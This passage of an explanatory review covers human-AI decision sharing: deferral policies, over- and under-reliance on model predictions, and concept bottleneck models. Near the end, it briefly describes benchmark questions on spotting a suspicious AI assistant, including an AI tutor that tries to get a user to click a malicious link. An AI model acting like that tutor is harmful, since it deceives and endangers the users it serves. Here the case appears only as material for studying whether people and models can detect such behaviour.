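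The records come from 1,501 American adults, who each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer, and saw the correct answer after every statement. The AI was OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, without web access.

| Probability shown | Right if the AI decides | Right if a person decides | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
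| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range.

### What the best policy gained

Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies on 2,000 other people. The table also gives the AI's accuracy by itself.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without predictions | 68.9% |
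| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without predictions | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% |

The best policy beat showing people every prediction by 2.6 percentage points and the AI alone by 1.6. All five results were within 1.6 points of the method's estimates, which is good support for its main assumption. The estimate was furthest off for people who saw no predictions. They did better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them.

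Almost all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The probability gives people little information in the middle of the uncertain range, and it is most informative near the ends, where the AI already does as well as the person.

People lost accuracy on the confident cases because they gave the AI's prediction too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. These estimates depend on further assumptions about how people combine evidence.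 In contrast, an earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves.

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement marked 100% than on one marked 50%. This is partly sensible, since they had less to gain from checking, and it seems to have made their own evidence only slightly less accurate.

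These averages don't show that automation leaves the AI's errors unnoticed. Out of 100 statements marked 81%, the AI gets 19 wrong. People would get about 21 wrong, because they would catch some of the AI's errors but reject a larger number of its correct answers. Automation is therefore the better policy if all errors matter equally.

The balance also changes as models improve. Using the same records of human accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with web access that was right 86.4% of the time alone. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement with the model's predictions in view, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

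### Too little response or too much?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* concludes that people relied too much on a model's suggestions, which looks like the opposite problem. The researchers selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident from each of eight sets. They showed 46 people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong.

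The 61% somewhat overstates over-reliance, because "adopted" seems to cover either of the two suggestions, judging by the fact that people gave the correct answer only 61% of the time on questions the model had right. On questions the model had wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were still right in 22% of cases, presumably because the second suggestion was correct. About 48% of all answers to the questions it had wrong were therefore wrong answers taken from the model.

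It is also unclear how much harm the suggestions did, since people were no less accurate with them than without them, even on questions the model got wrong. People who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. Many of the questions were too hard for these participants to answer correctly even if they rejected the suggestion.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they define the problem differently. Agarwal and colleagues say that people respond too little to the AI if they would be more accurate by always following it, whereas the other paper measures how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. Someone who accepts 60% of a fairly accurate AI's predictions at random responds too little by the first definition and also accepts about 60% of the AI's wrong answers.

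The studies also differed in how confident the AI was. The fact-checkers responded too little to the AI when it was confident. When it was unsure, they did about as well as a statistical formula that combined their own ratings with the AI's. The other study used only questions on which the model had low confidence, and it showed people explanations without a confidence score, so they had little reason to treat the answers as uncertain. A direct comparison would give the same people confident and uncertain predictions, with and without the confidence score.

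A model's confidence isn't always a useful guide to which cases people should check. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on three sets of questions about whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. Over all 952 test questions, the best way of choosing between human and AI answers raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect choices could not have raised accuracy above about 78%.

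### Which concept to ask about

A system can also choose which part of a prediction to ask about. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank the concepts behind a prediction by

a × uncertainty about the concept + b × expected effect on the label − c × cost of asking

where a, b and c are weights that the developer tunes on past cases. The system asks about the highest-ranked concept, puts the answer into the model, and ranks the remaining concepts again. Costs can reflect who has to answer. For chest X-rays, the researchers gave a cost of 1 to features that anyone could see and 10 to the hardest ones.

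The invented sparrow model shows why uncertainty alone is a poor guide to what people should check. The model missed the striped chest and gave the bird a 43% chance of being a Savannah sparrow, so it predicted Le Conte's. Suppose we also know how likely each of its concept values is to be wrong.

| Concept | Model's value | Chance it is wrong | Savannah probability if corrected | Label changes? |
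|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | No | 30% | 98% | Yes |
| White throat | Yes | 45% | 21% | No |
| Warm eyebrow | No | 10% | 4% | No |

The model is least sure about the throat, but only an answer about the stripes can change the label by itself. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) use a rule based on the chance that asking about a concept will change the label. If only one question is asked, that chance is 30% for the stripes and zero for the other two concepts.

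For deciding which cases to automate, they use a different score:

q × (1 − q) × change in the label's probability ÷ cost

where q is the model's probability that the concept is present. With equal costs, the stripes score 0.116, the throat 0.052 and the eyebrow 0.035. If checking the stripes took three times as long as checking the throat, their score would fall to 0.039 and the throat would come first. That can make sense when the aim is to make the model confident enough to decide alone. Learning that the throat isn't white would raise its confidence in Le Conte's from 57% to 79%.

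Skirzyński and colleagues also show that asking people to check more can add as much work as it saves. Their model checked blurry pictures of completed Sudoku boards against 27 rules and passed a board to a person when it wasn't confident enough. It could decide 59% of the boards without help, 71% when a simulated person checked up to three rules on each of the others, and 89% when the person checked all 27. But after subtracting the work of checking, the saving was 67% whether the person checked up to three rules or all 27.

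In the simulations by Chauhan and colleagues, choosing questions for each image worked better than asking them in a fixed order. The abstract reports gains of 5% to 10% over competing methods after five questions, while the results section reports 20% to 25% over any fixed order.

However, the recorded correct values took the place of human answers, even where a person couldn't have known them. In one of the paper's examples, the system asked about the wing shape of a bird whose wings were closed, because the model couldn't infer it from the photograph. A person couldn't have seen it either, but the simulation could answer because the dataset assigned the same values to every bird of a species. A policy that selects uncertain concepts will often pick those that people find hardest too, so it should also account for how likely the person is to know the answer.

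### When the person's answer is wrong

An edit usually replaces the model's value completely, so it improves that value only if the person is more reliable on that concept than the model. If someone is right about 80% of concepts, replacing the model's value with theirs reduces the chance of error on the sparrow's chest from 30% to 20%, but raises it on the eyebrow from 10% to 20%.

Even a useful edit can make the new prediction look too certain. The model first gave stripes a 30% probability, and if this person reports seeing them, that should rise to about 63%. The edit sets it to 100% instead, so the model shows a 98% probability of a Savannah sparrow. Allowing for the person's mistakes, and assuming the other two concepts are right, the probability of a Savannah sparrow should be about 77%.

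Skirzyński and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes with pictures of fictional robots. A model sorted the robots into two types using seven concepts, such as head shape. A simulated expert answered questions only about robots for which a correction had more than a 20% chance of changing the label.

| Concepts the expert could correct | Expert always right | Expert right 80% of the time |
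|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| All seven | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The expert who made mistakes helped most when answering a single question. With more questions, the wrong answers began to undo the benefit. An ordinary neural network without concepts was right 88% of the time, so the concept model with this expert's help did better only when the expert answered one question, and the advantage was very small.

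How much someone's edits help depends on which concepts they get wrong, not just on their average accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the expert with a language model that also got about 80% of the concepts right. It achieved 11% of the gain that perfect corrections would have brought, compared with 42% for the expert. Most of its errors were about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Human reviewers might show the same pattern if the details the model gets wrong are also hard for people to see.

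*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes models that learn when to leave a correction to an expert who may be wrong. A simpler precaution would be to test reviewers on each concept beforehand and ask them only about the concepts they judge more accurately than the model does.

### When even correct edits fail

A system can ask people to check only the parts of a case that it represents. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a model on robots with six types of foot and tested it on ten. The model had a separate concept for each of the six types, but the correct label depended on whether the foot was flat or pointed. Even with every concept corrected, it was right on only 77% of robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of those with familiar feet. A model with one concept for whether the foot was flat or pointed was right on 91% of robots with unfamiliar feet and 93% of the others.

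Questions in ordinary language can also leave out the part that decides the answer. In another form of assistance tested in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts, but all 17 answers about suspicious assistants were wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the task into questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

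Correct edits can also lower accuracy when concept values leak extra information about the label. Skirzyński and colleagues found this in models whose concepts had been labelled by another AI system. One such model's accuracy at identifying 25 bird species fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when the researchers replaced every concept value with the true one. A model trained on human descriptions of the same birds improved from 39.6% to 70.6% after the same change. Each result comes from a single training run.

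To find the cause, the researchers replaced concept values in similar models for the robot task with the models' own answers, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although no answer had changed. The models had been using information carried by the exact values, and any edit would erase that information. Developers could run the same test before letting people edit a model. If rounding a model's own answers makes it much less accurate, people's corrections probably will too, however carefully the system chooses what to ask.
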